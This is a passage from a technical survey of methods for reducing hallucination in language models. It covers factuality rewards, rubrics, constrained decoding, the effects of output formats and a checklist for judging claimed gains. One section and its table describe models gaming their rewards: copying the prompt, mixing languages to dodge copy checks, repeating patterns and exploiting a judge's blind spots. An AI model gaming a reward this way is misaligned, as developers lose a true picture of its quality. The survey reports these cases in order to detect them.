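The Meta study supports a graded reward for a different reason. A model can write one correct fact much more easily than fifty, so a reward that only penalises errors favours answers with fewer claims. Separate terms for detail and relevance let a developer reward the information such answers leave out and choose how much weight to give it. A graded reward also distinguishes an answer with one error in fifty claims from an answer with forty, whereas binary RAR gives both 0. If every sampled answer to a question contains an error,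 binary RAR scores them all the same and the model learns nothing from the group. If each answer made twenty independent claims, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, all eight sampled answers would contain an error on about 35 per cent of questions.

Neither paper settles the dispute. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe a VeriScore baseline with no relevance term, and the Meta ablation had already shown that a judge prefers the original model to one trained with a reward for precision alone. The drop on AlpacaEval is good evidence against optimising VeriScore alone, but it doesn't show that Binary RAR is better than the Meta reward with its relevance term. A fair comparison would train the same model once with each reward, using the same retrieved pages.

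### Rubrics for missing content

Neither reward specifies which facts an answer should contain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, add this information with a *rubric*, a checklist written for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft one, and a third model merges them into a list of at most 25 required and optional points. The coverage score is:

- 0.8 × the share of required points covered, if any required point is missing
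- 0.8 + 0.2 × the share of optional points covered, if all the required points are there (or just 0.8 if there are no optional points)

Their main reward is 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1P. C is the coverage score, and G is 1 if the answer has no unsupported or contradictory sentence and 0 otherwise. P again compares the answer with one from the original model. For the bridge passage, suppose the date and designer are required and the number of lanes is optional:

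| Answer | G | C | Reward before adding P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says only that it can't answer | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Date | 1 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| Date, designer and lanes | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Date, designer, lanes and an invented cost | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The complete answer with one fabricated claim earns some reward, but less than the refusal unless the judge prefers the complete answer, in which case both earn the same. In practice, a separate penalty for very short answers lowers the reward for a bare refusal.

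Wang and colleagues trained two models with several rewards. "Fully supported" is the share of answers with no unsupported or contradictory sentence, averaged over four benchmarks. CL-bench tests whether answers to unfamiliar tasks meet a checklist.

| Model | Reward | Fully supported | Rubric coverage | CL-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Support alone | 41.2% | 33.4% | 9.0% |
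| Qwen3-4B | Rubric alone | 9.7% | 54.6% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Support, rubric and preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 20.6% | 36.4% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Support alone | 51.2% | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Rubric alone | 14.9% | 52.8% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Support, rubric and preference | 38.2% | 46.1% | 9.5% |

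Rewarding support alone more than doubled the DeepSeek model's share of fully supported answers but cut its coverage by more than half. Using the rubric alone had the opposite effect, because the model tried to cover every point whether or not it had evidence. The combined reward improved all three measures for both models, though Qwen's share of fully supported answers rose by only 6 points. The rubric-trained models have an advantage on coverage because it is measured with the same kind of rubric used in their training.

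The preference term doesn't always help. When the DeepSeek model was trained with a reward that weighted support and coverage equally and had no preference term, 49.9 per cent of its answers were fully supported, and coverage was nearly the same as with the combined reward. But the trained model scored lower on creative writing than the original model.

### Checklists of what the model already knows

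A rubric may demand facts that the model never learned, which encourages it to guess. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by building the checklist from the model's own answers. Their method, KLCF, works as follows:

1. The original model answers each training question eight times.
2. A program extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia.
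3. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become the checklist for that question.
4. The supported and refuted claims also serve as examples for training a small model that estimates whether a claim is true.

The reward then needs no search during reinforcement learning. It combines *recall*, the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly, with *precision*, the share it gets right among the checklist facts it addresses. If the checklist has the date, the designer and the lanes, and an answer gets the date right, names the wrong designer and omits the lanes, recall is 1/3 and precision is 1/2. To cover statements outside the checklist, the reward also includes the small model's average score for the answer's claims. Smaller terms account for readability, format and length.

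The Qwen2.5-14B results show why both parts are necessary. FActScore here measures precision on biographies, and LongWiki tests long answers on topics from Wikipedia.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Checklist alone | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Truth estimate alone | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Both | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% |

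The truth estimate alone produced the most precise answers but nearly halved recall. With both, the model became more precise without losing recall. These runs started from a model without instruction training, which had plenty of room to improve. When Li and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version, FActScore rose only from 61.1 to 65.0 per cent. On LongFact, precision rose by 2 points and recall from 41.2 to 68.6 per cent, so the main benefit there was fuller answers.

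KLCF is also faster than VeriScore. After about 20 hours of preparation, it computed the reward in 2.0 seconds per answer, compared with 10.9 for VeriScore when both ran in parallel. However, its checklist can't contain a fact that the original model never produced, so the method helps a model express facts it has already learned but doesn't teach it new ones.

### Rewarding style only when the answer passes

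In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models more faithful without making their writing dull. A judge model marks the fabricated passages in an answer. If it finds none, the answer scores 1 plus a reward for writing quality. Otherwise, the score is minus the fraction of the text it marked, so an answer with a tenth of its text marked scores −0.1, however well written it is.

Training also starts with 95 per cent creative-writing tasks and gradually shifts to 95 per cent tasks with a source. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. Its two writing columns are Arena-Hard scores, for which a judge compares the model's answers with a baseline's.

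| Training | Fabrication in summaries | Fabrication in answers from documents | Creative writing | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness reward alone | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing reward alone | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5 | 12.4 |

The order of the training tasks may matter more than the rule that withholds the writing reward. When Yu and colleagues mixed the tasks at random, 4.1 per cent of summaries contained fabrications, which was no better than the result from averaging the two rewards. Starting with the tasks that have a source and ending with creative writing raised the rate to 9.6 per cent, above the original model's.

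The same judge supplied the reward and measured the fabrication rates. In a separate test on human-labelled summaries, it caught only 61 per cent of those with fabrications. HARPO could have learned to write fabrications that the judge misses, and these would not show up in the measured rates. Each experiment was run only once.

### Customer-support agents

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, had thousands of human operators' replies from a bank's referral programme to train a model on. But the operators could see records that weren't available to the model, and about a quarter of the 8,680 claims in their replies lacked full support in the documents and data the model was given. A model that imitates those replies learns to make claims that its inputs don't fully support.

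They therefore used only the verified claims as targets. The core of their reward is

p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

where p is the share of the answer's claims that the model's own retrieved evidence supports, and c is its coverage of the operator's verified claims, adjusted for whether it meets the customer's need. A fully supported answer that covers none of the targets gets 0.3, and one that covers all of them gets 1. If only 80 per cent of the second answer's claims are supported, it gets 0.8. Further terms reward searching and penalise broken service rules, missed requests and excessive length.

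The researchers first compared simpler rewards. A judge flagged 24.8 per cent of text answers for unsupported claims or broken rules when the model was rewarded only for precision, and 76.7 per cent when it was rewarded only for coverage. But the coverage-only model addressed the customer's need more often, in 86.8 per cent of cases compared with 61.8 per cent. Replacing the harmonic mean of precision and coverage with a version of the formula above that also penalised broken rules cut flagged answers from 17.2 to 12.3 per cent.

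The final model, based on Qwen3.6-27B, had 8.6 per cent of its text answers flagged, compared with 13.6 per cent for a model that imitated filtered answers from GPT-5.5. It also gave text answers in 88.9 per cent of conversations, compared with 60.2 per cent for the imitation model. Per hundred conversations, each model gave about 8 flagged answers, but the final model gave about 81 unflagged ones and the imitation model about 52. The final model met the customer's need less often, in 71.5 per cent of cases compared with 80.4 per cent for the imitation model.

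Human reviewers confirmed the difference in accuracy. In a randomised trial with real customers, they found unsupported claims in 0.6 per cent of the final model's answers and 5.0 per cent of the imitator's. These findings aren't fully independent of the reward, because the researchers had based ten of its penalties on errors that professional reviewers found in earlier answers.

In a later trial against the bank's older scripted bot, the share of conversations closed without a human operator rose from 63.3 to 80.8 per cent. That comparison covers the whole system, including its new documents and search tools, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. A closed conversation doesn't prove that the customer got help, but the share of customers who came back within 48 hours fell from 34.1 to 28.9 per cent.

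The first trial, which compared several candidate models, also showed that a judge calibrated on human preferences was a misleading measure of performance with customers. One version of the model was trained with an extra reward for matching the content and style of operators' answers. The judge preferred it to the final model in 74 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, but with real customers it closed only 78.6 per cent of conversations without an operator, against 84.4 per cent for the final model.

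### Forms of reward hacking and their signs

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, describe how penalising one kind of reward hacking can lead to another. They trained an insurance model with a reward from HHEM, the small entailment scorer. Text copied from a source is entailed by that source, so the model began copying the prompt. They added a penalty for long overlaps with the prompt, and the model started mixing Chinese and English, which broke up the matching phrases. When they penalised mixed languages, the model began repeating sentence patterns, so they penalised that too.

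HHEM measured a fabrication rate of 2.8 per cent for the original Qwen3-32B and 0.6 per cent for the insurance model. But HHEM also supplied the training signal, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to write text that HHEM scores well, rather than from fabricating less.

| Form of hacking | Why the reward rises | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Fewer claims give fewer chances of error | Precision rises while the number of supported claims or rubric coverage falls |
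| Irrelevant truths | Every supported claim counts, even if it doesn't answer the question | Precision and supported claims rise, but a judge prefers the original model's answers |
| Vague truths | General statements are hard to contradict | Answers contain fewer names, dates and numbers |
| Copying the prompt | The source supports its own words | Overlap with the source rises sharply, and answers include sentences the user didn't need |
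| Mixing languages | Translated phrases escape a check for copying | Overlap falls, but a single answer switches between languages |
| Repetitive patterns | A form of words that once scored well keeps scoring well | Answers to unrelated questions have the same structure |
| Exploiting the judge | The judge misses certain errors or favours a style | Scores rise with the training judge but not with another judge or human reviewers |

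Developers should look for these signs from the beginning of training. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the DeepSeek model for support alone, its answers became much shorter within a few steps. Precision would have shown only improvement at that point, but tracking the number of supported claims per answer could have revealed the problem before the rest of the run used more compute.

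## Combining the methods for a given task

To choose a method, a developer should start with the errors that the best baseline prompt still makes. The developer can read roughly a hundred wrong answers from the tuning questions and sort them by type to find the most common type of error. The table lists the method to try first for each type.

| Commonest error | First method | Access needed | Check that it worked |
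|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier: a name that isn't in the official list | Restrict that field to the list, with "none of these" as an entry | Logits, or a provider's structured outputs | Correct answers rise as invented names disappear, and the system still picks "none" when nothing fits |
| Omitted fact: the source has it but the answer doesn't | List the required facts in the prompt, sample several answers and keep one that states them all; require the terms during decoding if that fails | Text only; logits to require terms | The answer states more of the facts correctly and makes no more unsupported claims |
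| Ignored source: the answer contradicts a passage in the prompt | Put the passage next to the question and ask for a quotation; then try context-aware decoding | Text only; logits for the decoding method | The answer changes when the passage does, and accuracy on unaltered passages doesn't fall |
| Unstable answer: repeated samples disagree | Answer only when enough samples agree | Text only | Errors fall further than they would if the system skipped the same number of questions at random |
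| Confident guess: the samples agree on a false answer | Search for evidence; if that is impossible, train with a penalty for wrong answers | Text and a search tool; weights for training | Wrong answers fall sharply and most right answers remain |

Some errors fit two rows. If ten samples all give 1991 and the passage in the prompt gives 1987, the model has both guessed confidently and ignored its source. The developer should treat the error as an ignored source, because the date is easy to check against the passage.

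The budget may rule a method out. Suppose training costs £5,000 and each sampled answer costs 0.2 pence. Sampling ten answers instead of one adds 1.8 pence per question, so training becomes cheaper after about 280,000 questions. The choice also depends on whether the model can abstain. An agreement threshold leaves some questions unanswered, which is a problem for a form that needs an answer in every box, unless a person can fill in the rest.

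After adding a method, the developer should sort the remaining errors again, because a different type may now be the commonest.

### Calling a web API

Suppose a language model has to turn the request "save this project as a template" into a call to a web service. It must choose an *endpoint* (an address plus a type of request) and fill in the parameters. If it often invents endpoints, the method listed in the table is to restrict its output to permitted names, which come from the service's machine-readable specification.

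In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) tested this restriction, retrieval of documentation, and both together on 24 open-weight models, using 395 artificial tasks covering four services. Retrieval added descriptions of five likely endpoints to the prompt. The models wrote the whole call in one version of the test and only the parameters in the other. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published relative changes.

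| Method | Whole call correct | Invented endpoints | Correct when given the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13% | 31% | 26% |
| Retrieval | 22% | about 6% | about 25% |
| Constraints | 28% | 0% | 57% |
| Both | about 40% | 0% | about 49% |

The averages leave out models that never produced runnable code. Without constraints, seven models produced none on whole calls, and counting them would lower the 13 per cent to about 9. Part of the gain from constraints therefore comes from getting those models to write runnable code at all.

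Constraints eliminated invented endpoints, but 72 per cent of whole calls were still wrong. Retrieval helped the models choose the right endpoint, so combining it with constraints worked best for whole calls. When the models already had the endpoint, adding retrieval to the constraints made them less accurate, since they tended to use parameters just because the documentation listed them. They often added `opt_pretty`, for example, an optional setting that makes one service's replies easier to read. A developer could try retrieving documentation only to choose the endpoint and removing it before the model writes the parameters, though the study didn't test this.

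On 28 tasks taken from real code, constraints raised average correctness for whole calls by a relative 69 per cent, but lowered it for 6 of 23 models. The combination lowered it for 9. Each task is worth 3.6 percentage points, so the drops for single models may be due to chance. They are still a reason to test first, although Maninger and colleagues recommend constraints unconditionally.

Their prototype also cut the speed from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10. Most of that cost probably comes from the software. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured a slowdown of only 5 to 21 per cent for a simpler JSON constraint on a modern engine. (JSON is a common format made of named fields.)

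Constraining only the form of a model's output may not help. In Verma's tests of function calls, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already wrote valid JSON every time, and enforcing it left their accuracy unchanged at about 55 per cent.

### Summarising a record that must mention certain findings

Suppose a summary of an inspection record for the Kestrel Bridge must mention a cracked weld and a corroded bearing, and the baseline often leaves one out. The developer could proceed like this:

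1. Take the required findings from this record, not from a standard form. A form that always asks for cracks may produce one that the inspector never saw.
2. List the findings in the prompt and sample several summaries. If most still omit one, require the terms during decoding.
3. Discard summaries that omit or misstate a finding. The check has to consider meaning, not just whether the terms appear.
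4. Rank the rest by how well the record supports their claims.
5. Rewrite any unsupported sentence in the best summary, and keep the new version only if it scores better and all the findings are still there.

*Faithfulness-Aware Decoding via Constrained Optimization for Multi-Document Summarization* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) combines candidates, ranking and repair in a similar way for groups of news articles. The program ranks the candidates separately on probability, support, contradiction and repetition, then combines the ranks. Adding the raw scores would let probability dominate, because two summaries might differ by 15 in log-probability but by only 0.4 in support score. The program then attempts repair up to three times and accepts a rewrite only if it improves the result by a set margin.

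The study also shows that the decoding method can make ranking useless. With a beam of four, beam search produced four identical candidates, and six comparison systems got the same scores to four decimal places. Pandey and Singh therefore kept one greedy candidate and drew the others at random.

Repair raised the average support score by 65.7 per cent relative to beam search in a test on 17 groups of articles. That result justifies trying repair, but the test was too small to predict how much it will help. The constraints also don't require the output to include particular findings, so a developer with the bridge record would have to measure omissions separately.

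### Answering open factual questions

Suppose the system answers 300 factual questions without a source and gets 90 wrong. The developer samples ten answers to each question. The samples disagree on 35 of the 90, and nearly all give the same false answer on the other 55. Most of the errors are therefore confident guesses, which an agreement threshold won't catch.

If the system may search the web, the developer should add search first, then sort the errors again as for any task with a source. If it may not, the next step depends on access:

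- With text only, the developer can permit abstention in the prompt, add an agreement threshold, and compare models. Switching to a model that gives fewer wrong answers may achieve more than either.
- With weights, the developer can train the model with a penalty that reflects the harm of an error.

The developer should set the agreement threshold after training, because training can change how often the samples agree.

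### Whether an enforced format harms reasoning

Many systems need the final answer in a fixed format, but enforcing the format while the model is still working out the answer may reduce accuracy. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that format restrictions lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. The company dottxt replied that the comparison with unconstrained output was unfair.

Later studies measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format, though enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59 points.

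Verma found the opposite pattern on 200 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Requesting JSON helped two of the three models, while enforcing it lowered Llama's score by 25 points. In an earlier run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27 per cent in free text because its reasoning hit the length limit before it reached an answer, a result that could be mistaken for an effect of the format.

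Length limits also help explain conflicting results for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues found no loss when it answered competition mathematics in JSON. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a fall from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent on harder problems. Fan's JSON template required much more, including known values and a check of every step, and many answers reached the length limit. The model scored 80.7 per cent when prompted for the same detail in prose, so the longer instructions explain only a small part of the loss. However, GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even when it had enough space.

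Fan concludes that a format harms performance when a task takes a model close to its limits. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same free-text score as Haiku, 89.3 per cent, and lost nothing in JSON. A developer therefore can't tell from the free-text score alone which model will do worse when a format is imposed.

The newest test supports dottxt's objection. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, compared constrained and unconstrained decoding with the same prompt, expected format and reasoning. They also prove that a constraint which permits the right answer can't make that answer less likely:

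P(right answer, constrained) = P(right answer) / Z

Z is the product of the permitted tokens' total probabilities at each step of the right answer. It can't exceed 1, so masking doesn't lower the right answer's probability. If that probability is 0.6 and Z is 0.8, masking raises it to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Masking can raise the probability of a wrong but permitted answer by more, as in the Isambard Kowalski example.

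In a task that asks for the last letters of four names, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 86.8 to 89.9 per cent when its final answer had to be four letters. The unconstrained model lost marks when correct answers were in an unreadable format, so some gains of this kind come from better formatting. The proof also treats the reasoning as fixed, so it doesn't rule out Llama's loss in Verma's test, where the grammar applied to the whole output.

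A constraint can also rule out a valid form that the model handles better. *DConstrain* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. Letting LLaDA2.2 choose the order of the fields raised its function-call accuracy from 72.7 to 81.6 per cent, and every output was valid in both cases.

The most reliable remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. On the bridge question, it could first write "The passage gives 14 May 1987" and then fill in the date field under a grammar. Lee and colleagues used a second request to put a finished answer into the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. In Fan's tests, reasoning before formatting recovered about 80 per cent of the loss for Haiku and 87 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Nguyen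 and colleagues describe a version that turns on the constraint partway through a single reply and adds fewer than 15 tokens.

Letting the model reason before it answers matters for API calls too. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to reply with a function call, the model wrote no reasoning first, and its accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 60 to 10 per cent.

All these studies measure accuracy on tasks such as mathematics, logic and function calls. They don't show whether reasoning before formatting reduces unsupported claims.

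### When a required field forces an answer

A constraint can cancel an instruction to abstain. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models a social-media post that showed the number of replies but not their text, and asked how people had reacted. When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2 per cent of trials. When a JSON form required a value for sentiment, it invented one in all 40 trials. Ten of the 13 models invented a value in 100 per cent of trials when the form required one.

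Adding an "insufficient evidence" option reduced GPT-5.5's fabrication rate to zero, but the nine open-weight models still fabricated in 60 to 100 per cent of trials. Enforcing the form during decoding didn't help. Five open-weight models chose the option 12 times in about 200 outputs, always for how controversial the post was and never for the reaction itself.

The type of field also affects whether a model fabricates content. For a support call with no transcript, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials because it had to pick from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text, so it could write that none was available. When the transcript was present, it filled in every field correctly.

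Usman also tested an instruction not to infer sentiment. It reduced fabrication from 39 to 4 per cent when models answered in prose, but made no difference for four of six models when they had to fill in required fields. This part of the test had only ten trials per model, but the result is still a reason to repeat the abstention test when the output changes from prose to a form.

Restricting a model to a list of tools creates a similar problem. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) asked small Qwen3 models to choose one of ten tools or "None". With one-line answers in English, the restriction raised the smallest model's accuracy from 16.5 to 43.0 per cent when a tool was needed. When no tool was suitable, its accuracy fell from 59.0 to 35.5 per cent, even though it could still choose "None". *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a similar fall for Qwen2.5-3B, from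 83.6 to 60.9 per cent.

The effect varies. For the same Qwen3 model in Korean, the restriction raised correct abstention by 19.5 points, mostly because it replaced unreadable answers. But limiting the answer to one line had already lowered it by 20.0 points, so the two changes almost cancelled out. Comparing only the original system with the finished one would have hidden both effects.

No published study appears to measure how often requiring a term in ordinary prose forces a false claim. A developer can measure this by deleting the supporting sentence from the source and keeping the requirement. It is safer to have the model first say in prose whether the source gives the fact, and to require the field to be filled only if the answer is yes. This should work for models like GPT-5.5, but not for models that also fabricate in prose.

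### When training narrows the samples

Agreement among samples is useful only if the model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones, and reward training can reduce that difference. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics. Its answers became less varied, and it gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers, with a smaller gap between them. Adding a reward for entropy reduced the problem, and accuracy could improve without a lasting fall in entropy.

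Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that on 40 per cent of TruthfulQA questions, all ten samples from a trained model had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero on these questions, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Token entropy still gave a weak signal. It was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

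How much variety a model's answers lose in training differs greatly between models. Liu traced the loss to direct preference optimisation in one family, where the share of questions whose answers all had the same meaning rose only from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent at that stage. In Tulu 3, whose training also included rule-based rewards, the share was 0.5 per cent. A developer therefore can't assume that every trained model has lost its variety.

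Less variety isn't always a loss, either. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that entropy can fall because training removed errors, redundant wording or useful alternatives. If a model used to guess five different dates and now answers "I don't know" every time, its samples vary less because it has stopped guessing, which is an improvement.

Using agreement itself as the reward is riskier. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes how this training pushes a model toward its initial majority answer. If six of ten samples give the wrong answer "1991", training can raise that to ten of ten, and the error will then pass any agreement threshold.

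No published study seems to have trained a model with a penalty for wrong answers and then measured how much selection further reduces errors. Measuring this would require comparing four systems: the original model with one sample, the original with selection, the trained model with one sample, and the trained model with selection. Suppose that, at equal coverage, they make 30, 22, 18 and 17 errors per hundred questions, respectively. Selection then removes eight errors from the original model but only one from the trained model, and removing one error is probably not worth ten times the running cost.

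### A checklist for judging a claimed reduction

1. **What counted as an error?** The report should name the reference and say whether unsupported but true statements count.
2. **How many right answers did the system lose?** Look for coverage and right answers per submitted question, not just the error rate.
3. **Was the baseline fair?** It should have the same passages, permission to abstain and a similar budget.
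4. **Which part caused the gain?** Each component needs a test without it, and a combination needs a comparison with its best single part.
5. **How many answers did it repair and spoil?** Huang suggests dividing repairs by the answers that were wrong at first, and spoiled answers by those that were right. In the earlier example of 200 questions, 16 repairs among 60 wrong answers make a repair rate of 27 per cent, and 4 spoiled among 140 right ones make a harm rate of 3 per cent.
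6. **Did the test include cases where the method should hold back?** These include a missing fact, a list without the right name and a passage with an error.
7. **Could the output format explain the result?** Check how many answers hit the length limit or were unreadable in each system.
8. **Who judged the answers?** The judge should not have chosen the answers or supplied the reward, and people should have checked a sample from each system.
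9. **Is the sample large enough?** Ask for a margin of error on the difference between the systems.
10. **Does the gain hold on the system that users will get?** Repeat the final comparison with the same model version, serving software and prompts, on questions that nobody used for tuning.
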